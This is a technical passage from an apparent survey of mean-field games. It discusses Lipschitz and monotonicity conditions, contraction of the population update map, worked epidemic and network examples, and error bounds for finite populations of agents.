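Once Γ has a Lipschitz constant L, what matters most is whether L is above or below 1. Suppose random sampling adds a new error of size e at every step. After fifty steps, the accumulated error is at most e(1 + L + … + L⁴⁹), which is about 1,164e for L = 1.1, 50e for L = 1 and 10e for L = 0.9.

A finite L therefore gives a rate of 1/√N for any fixed horizon, but the factor multiplying it can grow exponentially with H. If Γ is non-expansive, the error grows only in proportion to the number of steps. This matters most in the stationary game, which never ends. Yardim and colleagues prove a 1/√N bound for stationary games, but it requires Γ to be non-expansive under every policy. They also note that L is at most 1 when neither the transitions nor the policies depend on the population, because Γ then applies fixed transition probabilities to the distribution.

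The constant L also affects computation. When Γ is Lipschitz with L above 1, finding a stationary distribution under a fixed policy can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which no efficient algorithm is known. A contraction avoids this difficulty because applying Γ repeatedly converges to its only fixed point. Repeatedly applying a non-expansive map may produce a cycle, as with the commuters who switch roads every day, but moving only halfway to the new distribution brings them to the even split in one step.

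A contractive Γ does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. Suppose each agent chooses one of two meeting places at every step. It arrives at the chosen place with probability 1/2, and otherwise a fair coin toss decides which of the two places it ends up at. Its reward is the fraction of the population at the same place. Γ is a contraction with constant at most 1/2 under every policy. If everyone heads for the first place, 75 per cent of them are there at the next step, so heading there is optimal. The same is true of the second place, so the game has at least two equilibria.

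Uniqueness by contraction requires the whole loop to contract: from a population flow to a best response, and from that response to the flow it generates. Guo and Laurière give a sufficient condition for a game with steps 0 to T. They assume that every flow has exactly one best response and that the best response has a Lipschitz constant L_BR in the flow. There is then a unique equilibrium if

L_BR × Σₖ (L_P + |S||A|)^k < 1, with k running from 0 to T,

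where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Their constants use the largest difference in any single entry instead of the ℓ1 distance. When the condition holds, repeating the loop converges to the equilibrium.

This condition is demanding. With two states, two actions, T = 10 and transitions that don't depend on the population, the sum is about 1.4 million, so L_BR must be below 0.0000008. In a finite game, the best response usually jumps from one action to another as the population changes, in which case it has no Lipschitz constant. In Guo and Laurière's example, the same action is best whatever the others do, so L_BR is zero. The sum is crude and overstates the difficulty, and a sharper estimate may show that the loop contracts in a particular model, but contraction has to be shown by calculation.

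### Monotonicity

The meeting-place game has two equilibria because a crowd attracts more people. Making the reward smaller would not help, since its sign is the problem. The **Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition** restricts the sign. In the form that Guo and Laurière use, it requires that transitions do not depend on the population and that, for any two different state-action distributions ν and ν′,

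Σₛ Σₐ (R(s, a, ν) − R(s, a, ν′)) (ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a)) < 0.

Monotonicity requires rewards to be lower, on average, where there are more agents. The standard example is congestion, R(s, a, ν) = R₀(s, a) − λν(s, a) with λ > 0, for which the sum over (s, a) of (ν(s, a) − ν′(s, a))(R(s, a, ν) − R(s, a, ν′)) equals −λ times the sum of the squared differences between ν and ν′. The game is monotone even with λ = 1,000, when the reward changes sharply with the population and L_R is 500, but it is not monotone with λ = −0.001, when the reward barely changes.

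Under this condition, all equilibria have the same flow. If ν and ν′ are two equilibrium flows, an agent facing ν could copy the policy behind ν′ and would produce ν′, because transitions don't depend on the population. Since ν is optimal against itself, copying cannot increase the agent's reward, so the total of R(ν) · (ν′ − ν) over all steps is at most zero, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. By the same argument, the total of R(ν′) · (ν − ν′) is at most zero. Adding the two inequalities shows that the total of (R(ν) − R(ν′)) · (ν − ν′) is at least zero. Monotonicity makes every term negative wherever the flows differ, so ν and ν′ must be equal.

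The copying step fails if transitions depend on the population, because the same policy then produces a different flow. So the theorem does not apply to the epidemic model or to a traffic model in which congestion determines when a driver reaches the next link.

**Weak monotonicity** allows the sum to be zero, and the equilibrium policy may then not be unique. If the reward in the meeting-place game is reversed, agents avoid crowds. When half of them start at each place, the population stays evenly split whether everyone tosses a coin or everyone always tries to change places. Both places are then equally good, so both policies are equilibria. They produce the same distribution over places but different state-action distributions.

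Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, compute equilibria under this weaker condition, without assuming contraction or uniqueness and without entropy regularisation. They keep a Lipschitz condition on rewards to get a convergence rate for their algorithm, and they require that transitions not depend on the population. They also report that a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues needs no Lipschitz condition under strict monotonicity.

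Contrary to their remark, weak monotonicity alone does not guarantee an equilibrium, because rewards can jump. Suppose agents at one place get a reward of 1 when fewer than half of all agents are there and −1 otherwise, while agents everywhere else get 0. This game can be monotone and have no equilibrium. Their Lipschitz condition rules out such jumps.

For transitions, monotonicity is a stronger assumption than Lipschitz continuity because it sets L_P to zero. Huang and colleagues call it the stronger assumption for this reason, but for rewards neither assumption implies the other. The reward −√ν(s, a) is monotone but not Lipschitz, and the reward in the original meeting-place game is Lipschitz but not monotone.

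### Which distance to use

When there are only a few states, ℓ1 works well because the empirical fractions approach their expected values in that distance as the population grows. This convergence fails for continuous states. If savings follow a smooth distribution, for example, any finite sample of households contains finitely many exact amounts, and the smooth distribution assigns them zero probability. The ℓ1 distance between the sample and the distribution is therefore 2, its maximum, however large the sample is. An ℓ1 Lipschitz constant then gives no useful bound, because the error it multiplies does not shrink.

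The Wasserstein distance avoids this by measuring how far the mass has to move. For N points drawn independently and uniformly from the interval from 0 to 1, the expected distance between their empirical distribution and the uniform distribution is at most 0.39/√N, or about 0.004 for 10,000 points. Convergence can be much slower in higher dimensions. Yardim and colleagues list a continuous-time bound by René Carmona and François Delarue that shrinks like N^(−1/(d+4)) when the state has d dimensions. For 10,000 agents, this factor is 0.16 in one dimension and 0.27 in three, compared with 0.01 for 1/√N.

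A function can be Lipschitz in one distance and not in the other. The fraction of households with savings of at least $1,000 is Lipschitz in ℓ1, with constant 1/2, but not in Wasserstein distance. If every household has $999.99 and gains a cent, the fraction goes from 0 to 1 while the distribution moves by only 0.01 in Wasserstein distance. The closer households start to $1,000, the smaller the gain needed, so the ratio of the two changes has no upper limit. Average savings are Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance, with constant 1, but not in ℓ1 if savings are unbounded, because changing the savings of 1 per cent of households can change the average by any amount while moving the distribution by at most 0.02 in ℓ1.

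The mean-field approximation can still hold in a model with a cut-off. For independent households, the fraction above $1,000 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√N, wherever the households cluster. In later steps, however, small errors from earlier steps have shifted everyone's savings slightly. Such a shift can change the fraction a lot only if many households are close to the cut-off, so the model needs a separate argument about how many are.

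Rounding savings to the nearest cent makes the state space finite but doesn't solve the problem. The fraction is then Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, but its constant is 100 per dollar, and a finer grid makes the constant larger. Savings between $0 and $1,000 would have about S = 100,000 states. For N = 10,000 households, the bound √((S−1)/N) on the ℓ1 sampling error is then about 3.2, which exceeds the largest possible ℓ1 distance of 2.

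### Smoothness in an agent's own state

The three conditions at the start of this section don't restrict how R and P vary with s, and they don't need to when there are finitely many states and distributions are compared in ℓ1 distance. If the value of an agent's future rewards is between 0 and 10 in every state, an ℓ1 change of 0.1 in its next-state distribution changes the expected value by at most 0.5, however unevenly the value varies from state to state.

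A change that is small in Wasserstein distance can still make the agent almost certain to end up in a slightly different state. The effect of such a change is small only if neighbouring states have similar values, so the value function V, which gives the best expected total reward from each state, must be Lipschitz in the agent's own state.

Saldi (2023), in *Linear Mean-Field Games with Discounted Cost*, obtains this from smooth costs and transitions. Let K_R and K_P be the Lipschitz constants of rewards and transitions in the agent's own state. If two agents start a distance d apart and take the same action, their rewards differ by at most K_R d and their next-state distributions by at most K_P d. The constant K_V of the value function therefore satisfies K_V ≤ K_R + γK_P K_V, which gives

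K_V ≤ K_R / (1 − γK_P), provided that γK_P < 1.

With K_R = 1, γ = 0.9 and K_P = 1, the bound is 10. With K_P = 1.2 there is no bound, because initial differences grow faster than discounting shrinks them. Saldi notes that without a Lipschitz value function, the other assumptions would have to be considerably stronger, for instance requiring transitions to be smooth in total variation.

Policies must also be Lipschitz in the state if populations are compared by Wasserstein distance. If households with $999 stay and those with $1,000 move to another city, two populations that were a dollar apart can end up hundreds of miles apart. Such a jump can multiply the Wasserstein distance by any factor. It doesn't increase the ℓ1 distance, because ℓ1 already counts the two populations as completely different. Saldi prevents these jumps by assuming that an agent's total cost is strongly convex in its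 action, meaning that it curves upwards at some minimum rate. There is then a single best action, which changes gradually with the state.

Random observation errors can have a similar effect. In *Mean-Field Control with a Common Hidden State under Decentralized Observations*, Bayraktar and Kara (2026) study cooperating agents who each see a noisy signal of one shared state. They assume that transitions and costs are Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance, both in the hidden state and in the distribution of actions. They also assume that the distribution of signals is Lipschitz in total variation, so a small change in the hidden state changes the probability of every set of signals only slightly. Action probabilities then vary smoothly with the hidden state, even if the policy reacts abruptly to its signal. This gives a 1/√N rate, although the constant grows exponentially with the length of the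 policies' memory.

### What the main papers assume

The table compares these results. Two 2026 results for games do not require a Lipschitz constant for P. Guo and Laurière replace it with continuity and obtain existence but no rate in N, while Aydın and colleagues assume that the population does not affect transitions. Their rate measures how fast an algorithm converges in the infinite model and does not involve the number of agents.

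| Work | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and Laurière, existence | P and R continuous in the population | At least one equilibrium |
| Guo and Laurière, N agents | P independent of the population, R continuous | Approximate equilibrium for large N, no rate |
| Guo and Laurière, uniqueness | P independent of the population, R strictly monotone | All equilibria share one flow |
| Saldi and colleagues | Continuity; for N agents, also moduli that vanish and policies continuous in the agent's own state | Existence; approximate equilibrium for large N, no rate |
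| Yardim and colleagues, finite horizon | P and R Lipschitz in ℓ1 | 1/√N, with a factor that can grow exponentially in H |
| Yardim and colleagues, stationary | The same, and Γ non-expansive | 1/√N |
| Huang and colleagues | P and R Lipschitz in total variation; the true model is among the candidates | Bounds on the data needed to learn a game or control policy |
| Saldi | Costs and transitions Lipschitz in own state, action and the state of a randomly met agent; strong convexity; limits on the constants | Explicit error for N agents |
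| Bayraktar and Kara | Costs and transitions Lipschitz in Wasserstein distance, signals in total variation | 1/√N for control |
| Aydın and colleagues | P independent of the population, R Lipschitz and weakly monotone | Computation with error of order 1/√(number of iterations) |

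## Computing the Lipschitz constants of a given model

To apply most of these results to a particular model, the modeller needs its Lipschitz constants. If R and P have explicit formulas, the modeller can find L_R and L_P from them, then combine L_P with two other quantities to bound L, the Lipschitz constant of the population update map Γ. It helps to check how loose this bound is, because standard bounds on L can be far above 1 even in a model where errors shrink.

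### Reading L_R and L_P off the formulas

Suppose the reward is linear in the population, R = b₁μ(1) + … + b_Sμ(S), where the coefficients may depend on the agent's own state and action. The fractions always add up to 1, so whatever mass some states lose, others gain. Moving a mass m from state i to state j changes the reward by (b_j − b_i)m and changes μ by 2m in ℓ1 distance. The constant is therefore half the gap between the largest and smallest coefficients:

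L_R = (max b − min b)/2.

For example, a congestion penalty of −3μ(s) has the coefficient −3 for the agent's own state and 0 for every other state, so L_R = 1.5.

If the reward is smooth but not linear, partial derivatives replace the coefficients, and L_R is half the largest difference between two of them at the same μ, taken over all μ. The penalty −3μ(s)² has derivative −6μ(s), which lies between −6 and 0, so L_R = 3. The reward −log μ(s) has no finite Lipschitz constant because its derivative, −1/μ(s), is unbounded as μ(s) approaches 0. If s always holds at least 1 per cent of the population, the derivative is at most 100 in absolute value and the constant is at most 50.

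L_P is computed the same way, except that each derivative is a vector with one entry per next state, and the gap between two derivatives is their ℓ1 distance. Both constants are maxima over all states and actions, so a large value at a single state-action pair is enough to make either constant large.

Many models depend on the population only through an average, such as a price or a mean speed. In Amini, Cao and colleagues (2026), *Extended Graphon Mean-Field Games in Discrete Time*, players on a network respond to a weighted average of some function φ of the other players' states and actions. The Lipschitz constant L_P is then bounded by a product. If φ ranges from 0 to 10, the weights are at most 1, and a change of 1 in the average changes the next-state distribution by at most 0.02, then L_P is at most 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.1.

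### From L_P to L

The earlier bound L ≤ 1 + L_P + L_π assumes that movement between states fully preserves any existing difference between two populations. Usually it reduces the difference, because agents who start in different states may end up in the same one. A lemma that Yardim and colleagues use takes this into account. For policies that do not observe the population,

L ≤ L_P + K_s/2 + K_a/2.

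K_s is the largest ℓ1 distance between the next-state distributions of two agents who take the same action in different states. K_a is the largest such distance for two agents in the same state who take different actions. The paper writes K_μ for L_P.

The proof is in Yardim, Cayci and colleagues (2023), *Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games*. Let P^π(· | s, μ) be the next-state distribution of an agent in state s who follows π. The difference between two updated populations is then a sum of two parts:

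Γ(μ, π) − Γ(μ′, π) = Σₛ μ(s) [P^π(· | s, μ) − P^π(· | s, μ′)] + Σₛ [μ(s) − μ′(s)] P^π(· | s, μ′).

In the first sum, the same agents move according to different probabilities, which contributes at most L_P ‖μ − μ′‖. In the second, agents who start from different distributions move according to the same probabilities. Turning μ′ into μ means moving a mass of ‖μ − μ′‖/2 between states. Each unit moved from s′ to s changes the result by the distance between P^π(· | s, μ′) and P^π(· | s′, μ′). That distance is at most K_s + K_a, because the two agents are in different states and the policy may also give them different actions. Halving it gives the lemma. (The last line of the printed proof has K_s + 2K_a, but the paper's own earlier bounds give K_s + K_a and hence the stated constant.)

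Splitting the distance into K_s and K_a is convenient but wasteful. Without the split, the same argument gives

L ≤ L_P + θ,

where θ is half of the largest distance between P^π(· | s, μ) and P^π(· | s′, μ) for any two states, any population and any policy under consideration. This is the **Dobrushin coefficient**, which Akbaş, Saldı and colleagues (2026) use in *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion*. Since ℓ1 distances never exceed 2, θ is at most 1, whereas K_s/2 + K_a/2 can be as large as 2. The lemma can therefore give a worse result than the simple bound 1 + L_P, and the modeller should use whichever is smaller. If policies observe the population, both the lemma and the Dobrushin bound need an extra term of (K_a/2)L_π.

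These formulas also show that Γ is rarely a contraction under every policy. If agents can stay where they are, a policy of always staying leaves every distribution unchanged, so L is at least 1. This rules out contraction under every policy in models of robots that can stop on a grid or households that can leave their savings untouched.

### The epidemic model

Take the epidemic model from Guo and Laurière's book again, with w = 0.8 and a recovery probability of p = 0.3. As before, L_R = 0 and L_P = 0.8. The lemma combines L_P with two new numbers:

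| Term | Where the largest difference occurs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L_P | A susceptible person socialises, and the infected fraction changes | 0.8 |
| K_s/2 | Nobody else is infected: a susceptible person stays healthy, while an infected one stays infected with probability 0.7 | 0.7 |
| K_a/2 | Everyone else is infected: a susceptible person catches the disease with probability 0.8 by socialising and 0 by keeping a distance | 0.8 |

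The lemma gives L ≤ 2.3, which is looser than the simple bound of 1.8. One reason is that the lemma adds extremes that cannot occur together, since the action matters most when everyone is infected.

The Dobrushin coefficient avoids this. A susceptible person's probability of being infected at the next step is between 0 and 0.8, depending on the policy and the population, and an infected person's is always 0.7. These two probabilities differ by at most 0.7, so L ≤ 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5.

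With only two states, we can also compute the constant exactly. If everyone socialises, the infected fraction x becomes

0.7x + 0.8x(1 − x),

which has slope 1.5 − 1.6x. The slope is 1.5 at x = 0, so the Dobrushin bound is exact and L = 1.5.

This number describes the start of an outbreak well. Two populations that start with 1 and 2 per cent infected have about 7 and 13 per cent infected after five steps, so the difference grows sixfold. But the number is misleading for an established epidemic. The infected fraction settles at x = 0.625, where new infections balance recoveries, and the slope there is 0.5, so each step halves a small deviation from that level.

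We can extend this to a whole range of populations. If between 40 and 80 per cent are infected and everyone socialises, then between 47 and 69 per cent are infected at the next step, so the fraction stays in the range. The slope within it is between 0.22 and 0.86, which makes Γ a contraction there. The choice of bound has a large effect on how much an initial error can grow in twenty steps:

| Constant used | Value | Largest growth of an error in 20 steps |
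|---|---|---|
| Lemma | 2.3 | 17 million |
| 1 + L_P | 1.8 | 127,000 |
| Dobrushin bound, exact here | 1.5 | 3,300 |
| Exact, for 40 to 80 per cent infected | 0.86 | 0.05 |

A theorem that requires L < 1 for all populations excludes this model, even though the model is well behaved near its resting point. Choosing a different distance can't make the theorem apply, because when everyone socialises, the infected fraction can stay constant at either 0 or 0.625, and a contraction has only one fixed point in any distance. Looking for a policy with two stationary distributions is therefore a quick way to rule out contraction before calculating any Lipschitz constants.

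For general w and p, the steepest slope is 1 + w − p. This is below 1 only if w < p, in which case the disease dies out even if everyone socialises. The lemma can establish a contraction only under the stricter condition w < p/2. Assuming a contraction therefore rules out a lasting epidemic in this model.

The constant for a limited range holds only under a particular policy. If everyone keeps a distance instead, the infected fraction soon leaves the range. The constant is still enough for checking one candidate policy, because a single deviating agent barely moves the population, but an algorithm that tries many policies needs a constant that covers all the populations they produce. Random fluctuations can also carry a finite population out of the range, so an error bound that uses 0.86 has to include the probability of this happening.

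### Estimating the constants without formulas

If the model is a simulator, the modeller can choose two populations μ and μ′, estimate the next-state distribution for each, and divide the distance between the two estimates by the distance between μ and μ′. Apart from sampling noise, every such ratio is a lower bound on L_P. Even a thousand ratios below 0.5 do not prove that L_P is below 0.5, because untested pairs may give larger ratios.

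Random sampling is especially likely to miss crowded populations. If we draw distributions over ten states uniformly at random, the chance that a given state holds more than 90 per cent of the population is one in a billion. A simulator in which a road jams at 90 per cent occupancy would pass any practical number of random tests. A better method is to include extreme populations deliberately and then search for steeper pairs near the steepest ones found so far. If the ratio keeps rising as we move the two populations closer together, as it did for the square root and the jump, there may be no finite constant.

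Sampling noise raises the estimated ratios. With ten states and 10,000 runs, each estimated distribution has an average ℓ1 error of up to about 0.03, the same as for the fractions in a population of 10,000 agents. If μ and μ′ are 0.1 apart, the errors in the two estimates can change the ratio by about 0.6, so a model that does not depend on the population may appear to. Using the same random numbers for both populations removes much of the noise. If 3 per cent of the paired runs then end in different states, the two next-state distributions are at most about 0.06 apart.

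All this requires a simulator that accepts any population as input, which Akbaş and colleagues assume for their learning algorithm. Yardim and colleagues (2023) point out that many simulators do not allow this. Forcing a large number of simulated drivers into a chosen configuration can take a lot of work, and it may be impossible to start a complicated strategy game from an arbitrary position. With such simulators, the modeller can only vary the policies and compare the resulting populations. This covers the populations that matter most, but only those produced by the policies tried.

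For a neural network, the weights give an upper bound. Suppose a network takes μ as its input and ends in a softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function, such as setting negative values to zero, which never magnifies differences. A bound on the whole network is then the product of three kinds of factors:

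- For the first layer, take half of the gap between the largest and smallest weights in each row, and use the largest result. This is the rule for linear rewards again.
- For each later layer, add up the absolute values of the weights in each row, and use the largest sum.
- For the softmax, use 1. Akbaş and colleagues prove that if no score changes by more than d, the probabilities change by at most d in ℓ1 distance (at temperature 1, the standard setting).

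The product bounds L_P if the network represents transitions and L_π if it represents a policy. A reward network has no softmax, so the product of the other factors bounds L_R.

The product is usually much too large because it does not account for cancellation. A network that copies a number into two units and then subtracts one from the other always outputs 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0, but the product is 2. In a realistic network, two later layers with 64 inputs each and weights of about 0.1 in size contribute a factor of about (64 × 0.1)² ≈ 41, even though positive and negative weights mostly offset each other.

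Restricting the calculation to populations that the policies can reach tightens both estimates. The search for steep pairs then covers a smaller space and gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant over that set. Some of the network's units are always off for reachable populations, so the modeller can drop their weights from the product that gives the upper bound. Γ is a contraction on the reachable set if the upper bound on L is below 1 and Γ maps the set into itself. It is not a contraction there if the lower bound is above 1, and the result is inconclusive if 1 lies between the bounds.

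### How published papers check the assumption

In many papers, the examples are Lipschitz by construction. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) assumes that R and P are Lipschitz without computing constants for a general model. In its introductory example, agents go left or right and receive a penalty equal to the fraction of agents who made the same choice. The penalty is linear, so L_R = 1/2, and the transitions do not depend on the population, so L_P = 0.

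*Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (Eich, Fabian and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to agents who can change state at any moment. It assumes that rewards and jump rates (the probabilities of changing state per unit of time) are Lipschitz. Two of its three test games, another left-right game and an epidemic, are linear in the population and clearly satisfy this assumption.

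A finite constant may still be too large to be useful. One step of their convergence proof bounds how much the population's path can change when the policy changes. This bound grows exponentially with the horizon, the largest jump rate and the rates' Lipschitz constant. In their epidemic model, the infection rate is five times the infected fraction and the horizon is 10, which makes the bound about 10¹³⁰. They nevertheless compute equilibria for this game numerically. The theorem shows that their method converges if agents act randomly enough, but the constant is too large to determine how much randomness is enough in practice.

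The paper's remaining test, a set of randomly generated games with ten states, violates the assumption. The reward includes −log μ(s) to make agents avoid crowds, and this term has no finite Lipschitz constant near μ(s) = 0, so the theorems as stated do not cover these games. They can probably be extended to do so. The jump rates are random and do not depend on the population, so agents keep arriving in every state from all the others. If every state is occupied at the start, the fraction of agents in each state stays above a positive minimum, which gives a finite Lipschitz constant.

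Akbaş and colleagues calculate the constants for an example. Network users have a good or bad connection and choose between a stable, expensive route and a cheap one. If a fraction m of users has a bad connection, the probability of a good connection at the next step is a number from the table below minus 0.15m.

| Current connection | Stable route | Cheap route |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.85 | 0.78 |
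| Bad | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The congestion term gives L_P = 0.15. With the route fixed, changing the connection changes the probability by at most 0.10, so K_s/2 = 0.10. With the connection fixed, changing the route changes it by at most 0.14, so K_a/2 = 0.14. The lemma gives L ≤ 0.39. The exact value of L is 0.32, which occurs when users with good connections choose the stable route and those with bad connections choose the cheap one.

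The paper uses a cruder bound. Whatever the user's connection and route, the next connection is good with probability at least 0.53 and bad with probability at least 0.15. Any two next-state distributions therefore share a mass of at least 0.68, so θ is at most 0.32. The paper also uses a single constant of 0.20 for the effects of the state, the action and the population on transitions, so its bound on L is 0.20 + 0.32 = 0.52. Including the agents' response to a change in the population raises the bound to 0.71. This is still below 1, so the cruder bound is enough to show that the whole loop from population to response and back is a contraction.

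Constants from such papers still need checking before reuse. The paper reports a reward constant of 1.00, but this is the value of having a good connection, which is an effect of the user's own state. The population affects the reward only through a congestion penalty of 0.4m, so L_R is 0.2. Using the published figure as L_R would overstate the reward's sensitivity to the population by a factor of five.

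Papers often assume contraction without offering a check of it. Yardim and colleagues' 2024 paper tabulates eight earlier results on computing equilibria. Five assume that rewards, or both rewards and transitions, are Lipschitz, and three of those also assume that Γ is a contraction under every policy. One of the three, their own 2023 paper, does not test the contraction condition on an example in its main text.

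The assumption can also be hard to spot. According to the appendix of the 2023 paper, Xin Guo and colleagues' 2019 work on Q-learning requires positive constants d₁, d₂ and d₃ to satisfy d₁d₂ + d₃ < 1. Since d₃ is the Lipschitz constant of Γ in Wasserstein distance, this condition implies that Γ is a contraction. The appendix reports similar conditions in two later papers, by Xie and colleagues and by Zaman and colleagues, which justify the conditions by citing earlier work.

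## Bounding the error when agents compete

Suppose a modeller solves a finite-horizon mean-field game and gives the equilibrium policy π̂ to N real agents. The relevant error is the policy's exploitability in the N-agent game, which Yardim and colleagues bound for every N. They assume that the reward at each of the H steps is between 0 and 1, so no agent can earn more than H in total. They first bound how much the finite population differs from the mean field, and then how much this difference changes the rewards of an agent who follows π̂ and of one who does not.

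### How far the population strays

Let μ̂ₜ be the actual fractions of agents in each state at step t, μₜ the fractions that the mean-field model predicts, and dₜ the average ℓ1 distance between them. Agents draw their initial states independently, so d₀ consists only of sampling noise. With S states it is at most

σ = √((S − 1)/N).

The next step adds fresh noise. Given the current states, agents move independently, so the new fractions differ from their expected values by at most σ on average. The expected values are also slightly wrong, because the population moves from μ̂ₜ and not from μₜ. They equal Γ(μ̂ₜ, π̂ₜ), while the model predicts Γ(μₜ, π̂ₜ), and these differ by at most L times the current distance. Together,

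dₜ₊₁ ≤ σ + L dₜ.

Applying this repeatedly gives d₁ ≤ σ(1 + L), then d₂ ≤ σ(1 + L + L²), and in general

dₜ ≤ σ(1 + L + … + Lᵗ).

By step t, Γ has been applied t times to the noise from step 0 and not yet to the noise from step t. The sum 1 + L + … + Lᵗ is (1 − Lᵗ⁺¹)/(1 − L), or t + 1 if L = 1.

For ten states and 10,000 agents, σ is 0.03. At the last of twenty steps, the bound on the distance is 0.06 for L = 0.5 and 0.6 for L = 1. For L = 1.5 it is about 200, which tells us nothing, since an ℓ1 distance never exceeds 2. (Yardim and colleagues use a cruder estimate of the noise, about 1.25 S/√N, which is four times as large in this example.)

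If one agent deviates, the expected next distribution changes by at most 2/N, because only that agent's share of the population moves differently. This adds terms of order 1/N, which are negligible next to σ when N is large.

### What one agent can gain

When an agent switches from π̂ to another policy π′, its reward in the finite game is close to what π′ would earn against the mean field. Since π̂ is an equilibrium of the limit model, π′ earns no more against the mean field than π̂ does. The reward of π̂ against the mean field is in turn close to its reward in the finite game. The agent therefore gains at most the sum of the two approximation errors by switching. If π̂ is only a δ-equilibrium of the limit model, the bound increases by δ.

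The error is easier to bound for an agent who follows π̂. All agents then use the same policy, so each one's expected reward equals the population average, which depends only on μ̂ₜ. A distance of dₜ changes the reward in each state by at most L_R dₜ. The share of agents in each state also differs, which changes the average by at most another dₜ/2 because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

This shortcut is not available for the deviator, whose own path we have to follow. At each step, its transition probabilities are off by at most L_P dₜ, and these errors add up. By step t, the distribution of its state is off by at most L_P(d₀ + … + dₜ₋₁). This costs at most half that amount in reward, plus L_R dₜ for the direct effect of the population on the reward. (The printed lemma halves the wrong one of these two terms, but the constants in the final theorem are still valid.)

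Adding both errors over all steps gives, up to terms of order 1/N,

exploitability ≤ (2L_R + 1/2) Σₜ dₜ + (L_P/2) Σₜ (d₀ + … + dₜ₋₁).

The double sum has fewer than H² terms, and none is larger than the bound on the final distance. Exploitability is therefore at most of order

H²(1 − L^H) / ((1 − L)√N),

or H³/√N if L = 1. In the second case, one factor of H comes from noise building up in the population, another from errors building up in the deviator's path, and the third from adding up rewards.

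The table shows how many agents are enough to keep the gain over 20 steps below 2, a tenth of the largest possible reward. The middle column uses the simplified rate with all hidden constants set to 1. The last column uses the full sums for a model with two states and L_R = L_P = 1/2. For S states, the number of agents is S − 1 times the figure in the last column.

| L | Simplified rate | Full sums |
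|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 160,000 | 5,100 |
| 1 | 16 million | 105,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 trillion | 390 million |

The simplified rate shows how the required population scales, but it is too loose for choosing N. It is especially loose at L = 1.5, because it counts the final distance H² times even though the distance is much smaller at most earlier steps. A modeller who knows the constants should compute the sums instead. Even so, raising L from 0.5 to 1.5 multiplies the required population by about 76,000.

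### Stationary games

For stationary games, Yardim and colleagues assume that Γ is non-expansive, which gives dₜ ≤ (t + 1)σ. Discounting keeps the total finite. The sum of γᵗ(t + 1) over all t is 1/(1 − γ)², and the errors in the deviator's path contribute another factor of 1/(1 − γ), so exploitability is at most of order

(1 − γ)⁻³/√N.

With γ = 0.9 and hidden constants of 1, this bound is 1,000/√N. The largest possible reward is 10, so keeping the gain below a tenth of that requires a million agents. With γ = 0.99, the same relative accuracy requires 10 billion agents.

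The rate is still 1/√N when L is above 1, as long as γL is below 1, because discounting shrinks the errors faster than Γ magnifies them and the sums still converge. For γ = 0.9, this allows values of L up to about 1.11. If Γ is a contraction (L < 1), dₜ never exceeds σ/(1 − L), so a factor of 1/(1 − L) replaces one of the three factors of 1/(1 − γ).

### A game in which small deviations explode

Yardim and colleagues show that the exponential growth in the upper bound can be real rather than a sign of a loose bound. They construct a game with six states and two actions in which the mean-field policy fails unless the population is very large.

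The game proceeds in rounds of two steps. At the first step, every agent is on the left or on the right and chooses A or B. At the second, it is in one of four states that record its side and its choice. It receives a reward there and then moves to a side for the next round. If a fraction x of the agents were on the left, each agent goes left with probability ω(x), whatever it chose and wherever it was. The function ω is a ramp:

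- ω(x) = 0 if x is below 7/16;
- ω(x) = 1/2 + 8(x − 1/2) if x is between 7/16 and 9/16;
- ω(x) = 1 if x is above 9/16.

The ramp is Lipschitz, with L_P = 8, but it makes agents follow the majority. Their choices don't affect where anyone goes, so no policy can prevent this.

The choices do affect rewards. Apart from some small extra terms, the reward for A is the share of agents on the agent's own side divided by the share on the larger side. The reward for B is the share on the other side divided by the share on the larger side. An agent therefore has reason to choose A when it expects its own side to have the majority.

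In the infinite population, half of the agents start on each side. Since ω(1/2) = 1/2, the split stays even, and both choices always give a reward of 1. One of the small extra terms favours whichever choice is less popular, so the only equilibrium is for each agent to choose A or B with equal probability.

With 10,000 agents, a typical starting split is 50.5 to 49.5 per cent, one standard deviation from even. Each agent then joins the larger side with probability 0.54. With 54 per cent of agents on that side, the probability in the next round is 0.82, and with 82 per cent it is 1. After three rounds all the agents are on the same side and stay there. From then on, A always gives a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, so an agent who keeps tossing the coin receives 1/2 per round on average, while one who always chooses A receives 1.

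The next table shows how much an agent gains over 20 steps (ten rounds) by always choosing A while the others toss coins. The calculation assumes that the population starts one standard deviation from an even split and then moves exactly as expected, and it ignores the small extra terms.

| Agents | Rounds until all are on one side | Gain from always choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 3.8 |
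| 1 million | 4 | 3.2 |
| 100 million | 5 | 2.6 |
| 10 billion | 6 | 2.1 |

Multiplying the number of agents by a hundred delays the collapse by only one round. If the gain shrank like 1/√N, the gain in each row would be a tenth of the gain in the row above.

The proof has to allow for noise in later rounds, which may push the population back towards an even split. On the ramp, the expected deviation grows eightfold per round. Yardim and colleagues show that it grows at least fivefold in every round, with probability at least 9/10, if the population starts at least one standard deviation from even. They put the probability of such a start at 1/10 or more (for large N it is about a third). The average ℓ1 distance after m rounds is therefore at least

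0.09 × min(5ᵐ/√N, 1).

Fivefold growth every two steps is more than a doubling at each step. On average, all agents are on one side after on the order of log N rounds, and from then on the mean-field policy loses 1/2 per round. So exploitability grows in proportion to H unless N is at least of order 2^H, which is about 10¹⁵ for H = 50. Yardim and colleagues add, without giving the construction, that for other values of L_P some games need almost L_P^H agents.

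The explicit constants in this proof are weak. For 10,000 agents, they guarantee a positive gain only for horizons above about 110 steps, while the table shows a large gain at 20 steps. The theorem still holds, because the true failure is worse than it requires.

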